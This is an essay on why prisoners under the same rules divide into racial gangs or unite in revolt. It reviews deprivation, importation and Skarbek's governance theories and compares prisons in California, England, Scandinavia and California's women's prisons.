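# Racial Prison Gangs and Multiracial Prison Uprisings: What Divides or Unites People Confined Under the Same Rules

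## Total institutions and the puzzle of division under the same rules

A prison gang is a lasting organization of prisoners with exclusive membership, leaders and rules. Most large American prison gangs recruit by race or ethnicity, and in California's men's prisons they regulate much of daily life. A multiracial uprising is a revolt or strike in which prisoners of different races act together against the authorities. The best-known American case is the 1971 revolt at Attica, in New York State. Gangs and uprisings both arise among people who eat the same food, keep the same hours and answer to the same staff. Sociologists have argued since the 1950s about what unites such people against the staff and what divides them from one another.

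### The total institution and the pains of imprisonment

In *Asylums*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1961) used the term "total institution" for a place where "a large number of like-situated individuals, cut off from the wider society" live and work for a long time under formal administration. Prisons were his clearest example, but he also included mental hospitals, barracks, ships, boarding schools and monasteries. People outside tend to sleep, play and work in different places, with different companions and under different authorities, while inmates do all three in one place under one authority. They go through each day in a large group, all "treated alike and required to do the same thing together", on a tight schedule that officials impose to serve the institution's official aims.

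Goffman also described a basic split between the inmates and a small supervisory staff. Hardly anyone moves from one side to the other, and each side tends to see the other through hostile stereotypes. His account gives no reason to expect a further division among the inmates by race.

Uniform confinement means that the formal rules and deprivations are the same for every inmate, but practice may not match the rules. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived*, a study of prisoners' health, describes how American prisons classify each newcomer by race at intake. Administrators, officers and prisoners negotiate the classification from a fixed set of categories, and if they disagree, the official's choice prevails. Officials justify the sorting as a way to reduce violence. Prisoners can therefore live under the same formal rules after the prison has already assigned them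 to different racial groups.

What inmates share, besides rules, is hardship. Gresham Sykes studied the maximum security prison in New Jersey in the 1950s, where, according to the official abstract of his book *The Society of Captives*, about 300 employees governed some 1,200 men. Sykes argued that modern prisons had given up bodily punishment but still inflicted equivalent suffering, which he called the pains of imprisonment. An essay on convict history from the University of Leicester sets out his list:

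- **Liberty.** The prisoner loses contact with family and friends, and lives with the knowledge that free society has rejected him.
- **Goods and services.** His basic needs are met, but he owns next to nothing in a culture that measures people by what they own.
- **Heterosexual relationships.** Sykes thought this loss did psychological as well as physical harm.
- **Autonomy.** Staff decide when he eats, sleeps and works, and often refuse to explain their decisions.
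- **Security.** He lives at close quarters, for years, with violent men.

The state imposes the loss of liberty, goods, sex and autonomy directly, but the loss of security comes largely from other prisoners. A prisoner who resents the regime therefore has natural allies in his fellow prisoners, but if he fears for his safety, he also needs protection from some of them.

### The convict code

Until roughly the 1960s, researchers mostly thought the pull toward alliance was stronger. In *The Inmate Social System*, Sykes and Messinger (1960) reviewed several dozen published accounts of prison life and found much the same values across prisons. These values made up the convict code, the unwritten norms by which prisoners judged one another as individuals. The most rigid rule was never to inform on another prisoner, whatever he had done. A prisoner should also avoid quarrels, pay his debts, not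 exploit others by force or fraud, and bear hardship without complaint. He should neither respect nor trust the guards, and he should assume the guard was wrong in any dispute with a prisoner.

The man who lived up to all this was the "right guy". He kept his promises, shared stolen food with his friends, and didn't start fights or run from them. Prisoners also had names for men who fell short. The "rat" informed on other prisoners, the "gorilla" took what he wanted by force, and the "merchant" sold goods he should have shared.

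Sykes and Messinger's central claim was that the pains of imprisonment ease as prisoners move toward solidarity and worsen as they move toward mutual hostility, which would explain why convicted criminals preach loyalty. They argued that Hobbes's war of all against all would be even worse inside prison than outside, since an exploiter cannot get away from his victims and any one of them can ruin him by informing the staff. Smuggling also requires trust. Nearly every prisoner therefore gains when *others* obey the code of loyalty, including the prisoner who means to cheat. Some of the code's loudest defenders were among those who broke it, and actual conduct settled somewhere between solidarity and open conflict.

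None of these maxims mentions race. The code treats prisoners as a single class with a single enemy. It is less clear that prisoners ever were one. James Jacobs, a sociologist of Illinois prisons, points out in *Stratification and Conflict among Prison Inmates* (1976) that American prisons were rigidly segregated for most of their history. A code that observers recorded in a segregated prison may have described solidarity within each race's quarters and said little about relations between them. For California, though, Crewe's field of prison sociology offers some evidence the other way: 

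the political economist David Skarbek (2016), in *Covenants without the Sword*, cites earlier accounts which indicate that racial segregation among prisoners was less serious in the 1940s and 1950s than it is today. Crewe himself defines the code as an idealised model of inmate behavior, and "idealised" is the word to keep in mind.

*I have to be a man for my son* (2021) reports that researchers still find the code's themes in prisons, including loyalty, toughness and a ban on informing. The group to which a prisoner owes that loyalty may have changed.

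### Two explanations of inmate society

Sykes and Messinger's account is the classic statement of deprivation theory, which holds that prison conditions shape inmate society. If that is right, people who suffer the same deprivations should form one society. Race might affect friendships and insults, but it should not be the main basis on which prisoners form groups. Where it is, a deprivation theorist has to show either that conditions differ by race or that racial grouping relieves some deprivation, most obviously the lack of safety.

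The rival account is importation theory, which holds that prisoners bring their society in with them. In *Thieves, Convicts and the Inmate Culture*, Irwin and Cressey (1962) argued that thieves had a rule against informing long before prisoners did. They distinguished "thieves", who lived by the values of professional criminals, from "convicts", whose values came from a life in institutions, often beginning in reformatories. (Irwin had served time himself.) The thief wanted an easy sentence and a good name in the criminal world outside. One thief they describe worked in a prison bakery for his whole term because bakers ate well. He took no part in the bakery's illicit cocoa trade, which is why a convict would have wanted the job.

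These categories are not racial, but the argument extends easily to race. People from a segregated society will bring its loyalties and hatreds into prison, and identical rules will do little to remove them. Racial division in prison should therefore rise and fall with racial division outside.

Jacobs's Illinois evidence fits this up to a point. Four Chicago street gangs, three Black and one Latino, carried their leaders and chains of command into the state's prisons. One Black prisoner at Stateville who refused to join had to fight recruiters every day for more than a year. But white prisoners can hardly have imported their racial identity, because Jacobs found that most had seldom thought of themselves as a racial group outside. They learned inside that race mattered more than almost anything else about them, and in 1970 and 1971 they began to meet secretly to organize a common defense.

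In Skarbek's governance theory, gangs are institutions that inmates build when officials fail to enforce deals and settle disputes. He finds both classic accounts inadequate. If deprivation is the same in every prison, he argues, it cannot explain why prisons differ. Importation does not easily explain why prisons that draw on the same neighborhoods develop different social orders, or why those orders change quickly while little changes outside. The objection to deprivation theory seems weaker than the objection to importation because it applies only to the extreme version. Conditions vary between prisons, and Sykes and Messinger treated solidarity as a matter of degree.

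Leo Carroll's *Hacks, Blacks, and Cons* (1988 edition) suggests that the two explanations must be combined. Carroll observed a small maximum security prison in an eastern state from October 1970 through December 1971. Reforms there weakened solidarity among white prisoners and strengthened it among Black prisoners. Deprivation theory alone does not explain why one reform program would affect the two groups in opposite ways. Carroll attributed the resulting race relations to both prison reform, which changed conditions inside, and Black nationalism, an idea from outside.

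### California's four gangs

Tim Newburn, a criminologist who reviewed Skarbek's 2014 book on prison gangs, dates the first American prison gangs to 1950 in Washington State and 1957 in California. The California gang was the Mexican Mafia. According to the trade journal *Police Magazine*, it had no rival in the state's prisons until the mid-1960s, when opposition began to form.

| Gang | Founded | Membership |
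|---|---|---|
| Mexican Mafia | 1957 | Mexican American |
| Nuestra Familia | 1960s | Mexican American, largely from northern California |
| Aryan Brotherhood | 1960s | Mainly white |
| Black Guerilla Family | 1960s | Black |

All four gangs existed before California's prison boom, which Skarbek dates from 1981. The state held a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s, nearly 27,000 men in 1981, and more than 170,000 prisoners in 2006. The size of the prison system after 1981 may help explain why gangs came to dominate, but it cannot explain why they began.

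Jacobs reports 146 stabbings and 20 deaths in California prisons in 1973, most of which officials blamed on the four gangs. That December, after someone stabbed a guard to death, the state locked down its entire prison system, keeping prisoners in their cells around the clock.

Race largely determined whom a gang would recruit, but not whom it would fight or accept as an ally. Jacobs singles out the two Mexican American gangs, the Mexican Mafia and Nuestra Familia, as the main source of the bloodshed, and they were enemies. The Aryan Brotherhood sided with the Mexican Mafia against Nuestra Familia and the Black Guerilla Family.

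### The puzzle, and three outcomes

Prisoners in California have usually divided by race, and joint revolt has been the exception. This is puzzling because they share an opponent and grievances and, if Sykes and Messinger were right, have a great deal to gain from solidarity. A good explanation has to account for both division and revolt, and distinguish among three things that can happen when inmates live under the same rules.

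**Factional order** is a stable arrangement in which rival groups each control their own members and deal with one another as groups. The prison Carroll studied was an early example. Black and white prisoners mostly avoided each other and felt little solidarity with one another, but leaders on both sides stepped in to stop individual quarrels from turning into group violence. A prison like this can be fairly peaceful, so a low rate of violence does not prove that prisoners are united.

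**Unity against the authorities** ranges from a shared refusal to inform on other prisoners to a multiracial uprising. In Irwin and Cressey's account, thieves will join a riot when officials take away the comforts that make a sentence bearable, and institutional convicts will join when a change blocks their route to influence. A new administration that does both at once can unite men who normally ignore each other. Jacobs emphasized conflict between groups, but he allowed that political leaders could use the administration as a symbol to bring hostile factions together.

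**Violent disorder among prisoners** occurs when neither a common code nor faction leaders can contain a dispute. In an Australian study, *Violence and hepatitis C transmission in prison* (2020), a prisoner describes a brawl between Aboriginal and Asian inmates that began as a commercial quarrel over drugs. It became racial as men joined in on the side of their own group. Thirteen or fourteen men fought, and three or four left on stretchers.

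A prison can move from one of these conditions to another. A prison where factions keep order may be closer to revolt than it looks, because leaders who can restrain their members can also commit them to a truce with other factions.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Comparisons between prison systems can show which conditions tend to accompany gangs. They are weak evidence of causes, because California differs from England in many ways besides the size of its prisons, and Skarbek concedes that his cases lack the power of an experiment. Observation and interviews give more direct evidence of the mechanism, such as who stops a fight and what he has to lose if it spreads. But prisoners' statements about their rules are poor evidence of their conduct, since Sykes and Messinger describe prisoners who loudly professed the rules and broke them. A change in housing policy, such as placing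 men of different races in the same cells, lets researchers compare a prison before and after, provided that not too much else changed at the same time.

Histories of single uprisings record the order of events and the bargains that leaders struck, but they cannot show how many other prisons had the same grievances and had no uprising. Studies that compare prisons with and without riots can show this, though their measures of what prisoners wanted and who allied with whom are usually much cruder.

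Experiments give researchers more control because they can assign volunteers to groups in a mock prison and change one condition at a time. But the volunteers know they can go home, and researchers cannot ethically expose them to years of real danger. Researchers can also use AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps, often alongside other agents, and repeat the same situation many times under identical rules. These agents serve no sentence and have no bodies to protect, so any claim that they behave like prisoners needs its own evidence.

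## Theories of why prison gangs divide by race

David Skarbek's governance theory starts from needs shared by prisoners of every race and explains racial division as a practical solution to the problem of recognizing strangers. Other scholars treat racial hostility or the actions of prison staff as a more basic cause. These theories predict different results if prisons became smaller and safer, or if officials stopped using race to manage prisoners, so evidence could in principle distinguish between them.

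### From personal reputation to group responsibility

Prisoners want more safety than guards give them. They live so close together that one man's noise or poor hygiene bothers everyone nearby, and they have to share a few telephones and televisions. Many also want drugs or alcohol, but guards won't enforce drug deals. A Brazilian prisoner whom Skarbek quotes said that when a customer didn't pay for his crack, "I got no judge to complain to". Skarbek counts protection, settling disputes and enforcing deals as governance.

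Prisoners can keep order without gangs. Keeping order through a gang takes a lot of effort and is risky, because someone has to make the decisions and enforce them, and he may abuse his position. Skarbek expects prisoners to rely on gossip, shunning and the occasional beating, as they did under the convict code, for as long as those methods work.

Reputation and informal punishment stop deterring cheats when a prison grows. A man who cheats one dealer in a large prison can find another who has never heard of him and can't easily check his record. Those who do know about the cheating can leave the punishment to somebody else. Transfers make this worse because news of a man's debts spreads slowly between prisons. California had 4 prisons in 1945 and 35 in 2015, and a man often serves his sentence in several of them.

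According to Skarbek, California's prisoners replaced personal reputation with a community responsibility system, in which a whole group answers for the debts and offenses of each member. Clans have often worked this way in societies without an effective state. A dealer no longer has to know whether a buyer is honest, as long as he knows which group the buyer belongs to and whether that group makes good on its members' debts.

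This account helps explain several features of prison gangs that can look like mere ritual. Membership is permanent and exclusive because creditors wouldn't know which group to approach if a man belonged to two. Gangs turn away sex offenders and former police officers because answering for them would be a burden. They write down rules, keep records on troublemakers and give newcomers questionnaires. Most prisoners who live under these rules aren't gang members. In an interview, *Why We Have Prison Gangs* (2024), Skarbek explained that a new arrival has almost no choice but to affiliate with a racial group, but that relatively few men belong to the gang that controls it.

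### How many reputations a prisoner has to know

Skarbek gives an average of 710 prisoners per prison for England and Wales in 2015 and 5,200 for California in 2006. If everyone relies on personal reputation, each prisoner has to know the reputations of 709 others in the average English or Welsh prison and 5,199 in the average California one.

The number of pairs who might trade or quarrel grows faster than the population. Among 710 men there are 710 × 709 / 2 = 251,695 such pairs, and among 5,200 there are about 13.5 million, or 54 times as many pairs for roughly seven times as many men. If the 5,200 men divide into four groups, each of which answers for its members, an ordinary prisoner needs to know the reputations of only three other groups.

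This arithmetic makes the theory look a little stronger than it is. Four equal groups would have 1,300 men each, so a leader would have to keep track of nearly twice as many people as the average English prison holds. Skarbek writes that gang leaders know each member personally, which is hard to believe of 1,300 men. The claim is more plausible if leaders divide the work, and in the interview Skarbek describes committees of one to five men who run a single yard. The work of knowing who is trustworthy has therefore moved from every prisoner to a few specialists with records and deputies, and ordinary prisoners can get by with much less information.

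### Race as a cheap marker

Group responsibility works only if strangers can tell who belongs to which group. Otherwise, a man could lie about his affiliation to get credit, or start a fight and let the wrong group be held responsible. Prisoners therefore need a marker that others can see at a glance and that is hard to fake or change.

Skarbek thinks race is an easy way to tell which group a prisoner belongs to. Clothing doesn't work because prisoners all wear the same clothes, as *The Economist* noted in *Prison gangs* (2014). Tattoos help, but a newcomer may not have any. Skarbek adds that the theory explains why segregation among California prisoners was milder under the convict code, when prisoners judged each other as individuals and had little use for a sign of group membership.

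Everyone has to read a marker the same way, though. Prisoners learned American racial categories outside prison, and officials apply them again at intake. The theory explains why prisoners in a large prison need some visible way to tell groups apart, but it assumes that everyone already recognizes race as one.

Race also doesn't distinguish the Mexican Mafia from Nuestra Familia, since both recruited Mexican Americans. The division is between southern and northern California, and a stranger can't see which region a man comes from. Some part of the theory other than visibility has to explain this split.

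### One unpaid debt

Suppose a prisoner buys $100 worth of heroin on credit from a man in another racial group. The seller has never met the buyer but trusts the buyer's group to guarantee the debt. He would be foolish to give credit to a man with no group. The buyer uses the heroin and has no money to pay when the debt is due.

If the seller stabs the debtor, he may start a fight between the two groups. So he goes instead to his own shot-caller, the man who speaks for his group on the yard, and the shot-caller raises the matter with his counterpart on the other side. That leader can have his group pay the $100, make the debtor work it off for the seller's group, perhaps by attacking somebody, or beat the debtor badly enough to satisfy the seller.

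Skarbek cites a very similar case, which a former prisoner described to the criminologist Rebecca Trammell. When a member of his own group ran up a large drug debt, the man turned the debtor over to the creditors, who took him to a cell and beat him. The man said that otherwise everyone would have had to fight, which would be "bad for business and bad for us".

If the leader refuses to settle, dealers in the other group have reason to deny credit to all of his men, including those who have always paid. If the groups fight, officials lock down whole cell blocks and every member of the racial groups involved. Men who never touched the heroin lose their time in the yard, so they have good reason to watch what their friends borrow, and the leader has good reason to punish a reckless borrower early. The system is orderly, but the debtor gets no hearing that outsiders would call fair, and another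 man may be attacked over a debt he knew nothing about.

### The warden's interest in several gangs

Wardens can also have a stake in this arrangement. Roth and Skarbek (2014), in *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System*, model a prison in which gangs form around "exogenous characteristics", traits that prisoners have before any gang recruits them. A warden then acts to keep the market an oligopoly, with only a few gangs as sellers.

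In the model, the warden wants less contraband and weaker gangs, but he also benefits when gangs settle disputes and decide who gets the benches and basketball courts, because otherwise his staff would have to do it. Mizzi explains in *The Behavioral Economist's Case for Prison Gangs* that if there are too many gangs, the warden has to spend more on stopping fights within and between them. If there are too few, each one is large and powerful, and he has to spend resources on breaking them up. Roth and Skarbek conclude that the best number of gangs for the warden "is not zero".

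A bigger gang has more skills to draw on and more power over scarce resources, but past a certain size its members start to quarrel. Roth and Skarbek use this limit to explain why California's Hispanic prisoners divide by geography, a split that race can't explain. A single gang for all of them would be too large to hold together, so they form separate groups from the north, the south and the Fresno area.

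That answer explains why the split persists better than how it began. Nuestra Familia dates from the 1960s, well before the prison boom, when the state's Mexican American prisoners may not yet have been too numerous for one gang. A feud could have divided the two sides first, and their numbers could have helped keep them apart later.

Mizzi reports that, according to Roth and Skarbek, officers encourage new prisoners to join a gang for their own protection. This may mean that officers have lost control of the yard, but the model suggests that they may also be saving themselves work.

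### Rival explanations

**Imported racial conflict.** The simplest rival theory extends importation theory to race and holds that prisoners bring racial conflict with them from outside. If it is right, changes in race relations outside should appear inside after some delay, as new prisoners replace old ones, and the size of the prison shouldn't matter much. The milder segregation among prisoners in the 1940s and 1950s counts against this view, since few people would describe the America of those years as less racially divided than today's. But the evidence for that milder segregation consists of recollections and early studies, and official segregation at the time may have left prisoners with less need to separate themselves.

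**Self-protection by outnumbered groups.** A man may join others of his race because he expects a larger racial group to attack him. According to Skarbek, white prisoners fell from two thirds of California's prison population in 1951 to a quarter in 2011. If this theory is right, that change would have given them more reason to organize even if the prisons had stayed small and nobody had sold drugs. Jacobs described white prisoners in Illinois who met secretly to plan a common defense, which fits the theory well.

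Skarbek's governance theory also begins with protection, but the two theories differ over what creates the danger. In his, it comes from any predator or cheat whom officials and personal reputation fail to restrain, and the total number of prisoners matters most. If outnumbered groups are defending themselves, the *proportions* matter most, and the smallest group should organize first and most tightly, whatever its race. A Cato Institute review of Skarbek's book, *The Social Order of the Underworld*, describes the other racial gangs as responses to the first one. Fear of a rival group could then explain the later gangs, but the first must have had another cause.

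**Division encouraged by staff.** In *The Invisible Hand of the State*, Weide (2020) argues that California prison staff and administrators provoked conflicts between gangs and helped create the conditions in which gangs emerged. His evidence comes from interviews, earlier histories and the state prison department's annual reports. He mainly disputes the view that gang members are simply violent by nature. He also disagrees with scholars who, as he reads them, make official racial sorting the primary cause of racial factions, although he agrees that it contributed.

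Much of what staff do fits both Weide's account and Roth and Skarbek's. Under either, wardens might prefer four gangs to one, and transfer prisoners to break up a gang that had grown too strong. The accounts differ on whether staff would deliberately start fights. In Roth and Skarbek's, wardens tolerate gangs because gangs save them trouble, so they have no reason to provoke a gang war. A documented pattern of staff setting groups against each other would therefore support Weide, while evidence that staff merely relied on existing gangs would fit either account.

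| Explanation | Racial division should grow when | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Prisons get larger, or officials protect prisoners less | Strong racial gangs in small, safe prisons |
| Imported conflict | Racial conflict grows where prisoners come from | Very different levels of division in prisons that draw on the same neighborhoods |
| Self-protection | A group's share of the population shrinks | The largest group organizing first and most tightly |
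| Staff | Officials sort by race or provoke conflict | Equally strong racial gangs where officials do neither |

More than one of these causes can be at work in the same prison, and a change in one often brings a change in another. California's prisons grew, became less white and acquired gangs over the same decades, so a single trend from the state can't show which causes were responsible.

### Objections to the rational-choice account

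Skarbek uses rational choice theory, which explains people's behavior by what they want and which actions would get it. Newburn finds most of Skarbek's argument convincing but thinks it underplays race. He writes that racism can't fully explain the rise of gangs, but that race is undeniably the feature American prison gangs organize around. He also worries that explaining gangs through calculated advantage neglects emotion.

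Skarbek (2014) replies that racism and a taste for violence do not explain *where* gangs are active. This is a good answer to the claim that prisoners form gangs because they are racists. If there are racists in every kind of prison but gangs in only some, something else must make the difference. It is a weaker answer to Newburn, because even if racism does not explain why gangs exist, it could still explain why they divide by race, or why members accept such harsh discipline from men of their own race. Skarbek says in the interview that many gangs would describe their work as a political project for their people, and he leaves open how far that is true.

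Prisoners' own explanations don't settle the question either. In his later book, *Divide & Conquer* (2022), Weide reports that gang members in Los Angeles and California's prisons rarely name plain bigotry as the root cause of racial gang conflict. That fits Skarbek's view, but people seldom attribute their own conduct to bigotry. The alliance between the Aryan Brotherhood and the Mexican Mafia is better evidence for his view, because a white gang set race aside when it had something to gain. But this shows only that gangs will form alliances across race, since neither gang opened its membership.

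Another objection is that gangs cause much of the violence they claim to protect people from. Mizzi quotes Roth and Skarbek as noting that the inmate homicide rate fell by 94% between 1973 and 2003 while gangs grew. But California's four gangs were already fighting by 1973, which makes it an odd starting point. The decline may show that established gangs fight less than new ones, or it may have little to do with gangs.

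In the interview, Skarbek makes a more careful claim. He says he has never argued that violence falls when gangs appear. He compares today's large, diverse prisons with the same prisons without gangs, which he thinks would be more violent until something like gangs emerged or the state hired far more guards. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe those same prisons without gangs. He also grants that prison management improved over the period and that the data can't separate its effect from that of gangs. The claim that gangs reduce violence on balance therefore remains a deduction from the theory, and one can accept his account of why gangs form without accepting that claim.

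A sceptic could object that an ingenious economist can find a use for almost any custom once he knows it exists. I would expect sceptics to press this objection hardest, but neither review raises it.

Some Soviet Gulag camps were very large and had no prison gangs, which looks like a counterexample to Skarbek's theory. Skarbek answers that Gulag officials were oppressive rather than negligent, so prisoners had no room to organize or trade. That may well be true, but the theory is testable only if researchers can rate the quality of official control *before* they check whether a prison has gangs.

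Skarbek concedes in the interview that he can't do causal inference on this subject. He defends a modest version of rational choice theory. He says that if prisoners keep a practice going for years, an outsider should assume they have reasons for it, even though they don't add up probabilities. He predicts that gangs would become much less powerful if California added 100 prisons to its 31 or so. He also predicts that women in the state's prisons, who don't form gangs now, would begin to if the state locked up 20 times as many of them.

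A series of California laws known as realignment amounted to a small version of the first test, reducing the state's prison population while the population of its county jails grew sharply. Skarbek has the impression that gang warfare in the prisons has since declined and that gangs have become more important in the jails. Both changes are in the direction he would predict, but he calls the first a casual observation and the second anecdotal. Realignment also changed which offenders went to prison and which went to jail.

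### What gang leaders lose in a revolt

The theory implies that gangs have a reason to prevent revolts, because trade needs an open yard. Skarbek, in *What prisons can teach us about economics*, argues that gangs make substantial profits from drugs when the yard is peaceful, and so have an incentive to control chaotic violence. *Strategic Anarchy*, another economic model of prison violence, likewise treats gangs as profit-seeking suppliers that hold the wider population in check. One of Trammell's interviewees, speaking from experience, said that a man can earn good money in prison and that "shot-callers hate it when you're in lockdown".

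This incentive could be strong. Even if nobody punishes him, a leader gains from a revolt only if the value to him of the concessions it might win, multiplied by the chance of winning them, is greater than the income he would lose during a lockdown. Suppose he earns $2,000 a month, expects a three-month lockdown and thinks the revolt has a one in ten chance of success. The concessions would have to be worth more than $60,000 to him. Better food and more visits are unlikely to be worth that much to a man who is already doing well.

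An ordinary prisoner has less to lose from a protest than a gang leader does. A lockdown takes away his yard time and visits but no income, and he may care a good deal about the food. Governance theory therefore predicts that leaders will use their authority to stop a protest that many of their own men would like to join. It also predicts that leaders will do this less where officials have already cut them off from trade. A man in permanent isolation has almost no trade income to lose, so even a small chance of better conditions may make a protest worthwhile.

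Gang leaders may also benefit from disorder. Lessing (2016) argues in *Counterproductive punishment* that the strongest prison gangs orchestrate mass violence to gain bargaining power with the state. If officials depend on gangs to keep a prison quiet, a leader can threaten to stop doing so, and the threat is stronger if he has carried it out before. Leaders who prefer quiet because unplanned violence interrupts business may still want a planned revolt that backs a demand.

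Group responsibility would make such a revolt easier to arrange. In a prison of 5,200 men who knew one another only as individuals, an organizer would have to win over thousands of people who had no reason to trust him. If the same men were divided into four groups, each controlled by a leader, the leaders would have only six pairs of groups to reconcile.

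## Comparisons of prisons with and without racial gangs

Racial gangs dominate men's prisons in California, but not the state's women's prisons or prisons in England or Scandinavia. Skarbek uses these differences to test whether official neglect and large numbers of prisoners produce gangs, as governance theory predicts. To study the effect of neglect, he compares extremes, with Brazil and Bolivia at one end and Scandinavia at the other. To study the effect of size, he compares otherwise fairly similar places, such as California and England, so that fewer other differences could explain the result. He relies on other people's fieldwork, including ethnographies, interviews and the accounts of former prisoners.

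### California's men's prisons before and after growth

Between the 1940s and 2006, as California's prison population grew from a few thousand to more than 170,000, racial gangs replaced the loose groups that had existed under the convict code. The theory predicts this change, but the timing fits less well. The four main gangs formed before the prison boom, so the growth that helped create them must have been the much smaller rise before 1981, and later growth can only have strengthened them.

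The prisoners also became more ethnically diverse. Skarbek measures diversity by the approximate probability that two randomly chosen prisoners belong to different ethnic groups. This probability rose by 23% between 1951 and 2011, to 0.69, which implies that it was about 0.56 in 1951.

In Justice Trends' *What do we know about American prison gangs?*, the political scientist Danilo Freire attributes the decline of the convict code partly to a vast inflow of prisoners who didn't know it. This explanation depends on how quickly new prisoners arrive rather than how many a prison holds. If he is right, a large prison where men stay for decades might keep its code while a small one with constant turnover loses it. The two effects are hard to separate in California because the number of prisoners and the rate of new arrivals rose together.

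### English prisons

England and Wales had 120 prisons in November 2015. The largest held 1,677, while the smallest of California's men's prisons held 2,160.

Skarbek's main evidence on English gangs comes from the sociologist Coretta Phillips, who studied two prisons in Kent: Maidstone, a medium security prison for men, and Rochester, which held men aged 18 to 21. The project produced 110 interviews and 1,079 hours of observation. Phillips (2012) reports in *'It ain't nothing like America with the Bloods and the Crips'* that prisoners categorically denied that formal gangs existed. Dealers worked for themselves, and a fight between two men usually didn't draw in their groups.

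*Gang activity in English prisons*, an older survey of 374 staff in 16 prisons, recorded the most gang-related activity in medium security men's prisons and young offender institutions. Phillips studied these two types, so she had not picked places with unusually little gang activity.

Race still mattered at Rochester, which held 385 young men. *Negotiating identities* (Phillips, 2008) describes an exercise yard where most prisoners gathered in a white group at one end or a Black group at the other, while a few moved between them. Prisoners mixed more around the pool tables in the evening. They said they disapproved of racism, and some punished it violently. After one man used a racist slur, a group of Black prisoners stamped on him and flushed his head in the toilet.

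Neighborhood often mattered more than race. A white prisoner from West London said he would spend time with anyone from there, whatever their color. Men from the same area felt some duty to back each other in disputes, which is a weak form of group responsibility. When Black prisoners from South London fought Black prisoners from East London over a quarrel that had started in another prison, the governor transferred five ringleaders. But Phillips found no group at Rochester with the exclusive membership and chain of command of a Californian gang.

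Other English prisons seem to fit the theory less well. *Gangs, Race, and 'the Street' in Prison*, a thesis on Greater Manchester, describes a strong gang influence in two men's prisons. Powis, Dixon and Woodhams (2019), in *Exploring the Nature of Muslim Groups and Related Gang Activity*, interviewed 83 prisoners and 73 staff in three high security prisons. The interviewees described a large and diverse Muslim brotherhood, most of whose members wanted friendship and a way to practice their faith, and a small gang within it that had little interest in religion. The gang had leaders for the whole prison, each wing and each landing, as well as recruiters and enforcers, and the interviewees thought it moved most of the contraband. Its members needed a leader's permission to use violence.

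Powis and colleagues warn that gang members may have hidden the problem and that victims may have overstated it. If the accounts are broadly right, though, even a prison holding far fewer men than any of California's did in 2015 can have an organized gang. The gang in these accounts also recruited by faith. Its recruiters pressed other men to convert, which the Aryan Brotherhood could not do because nobody can convert to a race.

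The wider society may explain part of the difference between England and California. Rochester's prisoners had grown up with official talk of multiculturalism, and the prison repeated it constantly. *U of A research project finds unexpected resistance to extremism* (The Gateway, 2020) reports something similar in Alberta, where researchers interviewed more than 800 prisoners and found a pride in Canadian multiculturalism that seemed to make prison culture hostile to extremists. But a prison culture hostile to extremism can still include racial gangs, and a man who believes in multiculturalism can still side with his own racial group in a fight.

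### Scandinavian prisons and the Los Angeles jail

Prisons in Norway, Denmark and Sweden hold an average of 88, 70 and 68 people respectively. They have about one member of staff per prisoner, compared with about one for every two prisoners in England and Wales. Norwegian officers train for two years on full pay. Scandinavian prisoners usually have their own cells, and they work or study full time.

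Skarbek finds little sign of inmate government there. Prisoners in one Norwegian maximum security prison shunned men they considered dangerous and men who whined too much. At another, Kollen, prisoners shared drugs instead of selling them. The prison supplied the drugs to treat addiction, in doses that many men considered too large. Prisoners smuggled part of their dose back to the unit and gave it away, expecting others to do the same for them later. One man said it was impossible to get into debt. Prisoners therefore didn't need a gang to collect debts.

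This fits governance theory, but it would fit almost any other theory equally well. Kollen's units held 20 to 30 men, many of whom already knew each other. All of them were ethnic Norwegians from the same nearby city, so there were no racial groups for them to divide into.

A comparison within Los Angeles County's jail is more useful because it keeps the city and the surrounding society the same. Gangs have great power in the jail's general population, but not in its dorms for gay and transgender prisoners, which hold about 100 people each. Many of the dorms' residents have been jailed before and recognize people when they return. Officials also supervise the dorms unusually well because the dorms are politically sensitive. The comparison weakens the case that the wider society is the main cause of gang power, but it doesn't show whether size, familiarity, supervision or other differences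 between the dorms' residents and other prisoners explain why gangs have less power there.

### California's women's prisons

California's women's prisons show that diversity alone doesn't produce racial gangs. The women live under the same state government as the men and are just as diverse. In 2011 the probability that two randomly chosen prisoners differed in ethnicity was 0.70 for women and 0.69 for men. Yet the women did not form gangs or separate by race. Many joined small "families" in which prisoners took the roles of mother, father or cousin, and a woman could have ties to more than one. They also didn't demand to know what a newcomer had been convicted of, as men often do.

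Skarbek attributes the difference to population size. California held about 5,400 women and more than 127,000 men in 2015. But these are statewide totals, and a few thousand prisoners can still fill a very large prison. The Madera County Grand Jury's *Central California Women's Facility Chowchilla* (2016) gives that prison's population as 3,614 in 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *California adds another private prison* (2014) put it at 182% of capacity that spring. Its population fell to 2,644 after the ballot measure Proposition 47. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Chowchilla Prisons, California* lists more than 3,100 women there in 2015, a figure that may date from earlier in the year, and 3,158 men in the prison next door.

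At its peak in 2014, Chowchilla held five times as many people as the average English prison and two thirds more than California's smallest men's prison held in 2015. If a prison's population determines whether gangs form, Chowchilla should have had them.

The other women's prisons were much smaller. In December 2020, according to the Prison Law Office (2020), Chowchilla held 2,034 women, the California Institution for Women held 1,089 and a facility at Folsom held 77.

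A defender of the theory could reply that what matters is how many strangers a prisoner may meet over a whole sentence. All new women prisoners passed through Chowchilla, where processing took about 65 days. There were few other places to send them, so a woman's reputation could follow her more easily than a man's.

This is a reasonable reply, but it creates a problem for the comparison with England. England and Wales held about 86,000 prisoners in 2015 and moved them between prisons, sometimes along with their feuds. California had four racial gangs when it held fewer than 27,000 men. So neither prison size nor system size alone puts all the cases in the right order. The theory can still fit these cases if it requires both large prisons and a large system, which only California's men have in these comparisons. But that condition was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs testing on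 new cases.

Some men's prisons in California may now be about as small as the women's prison at Chowchilla. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Monthly Report of Population* (2024) lists 1,750 prisoners at the California Correctional Institution, a men's prison, and 2,196 at Chowchilla. The department's *Monthly Report of Population* (2026) lists 2,201 at the California Men's Colony and 2,168 at Chowchilla at the end of 2025. Researchers could check whether gangs have weakened in the men's prisons that shrank the most, which would be a fairer test of the effect of prison size than any comparison of men with women.

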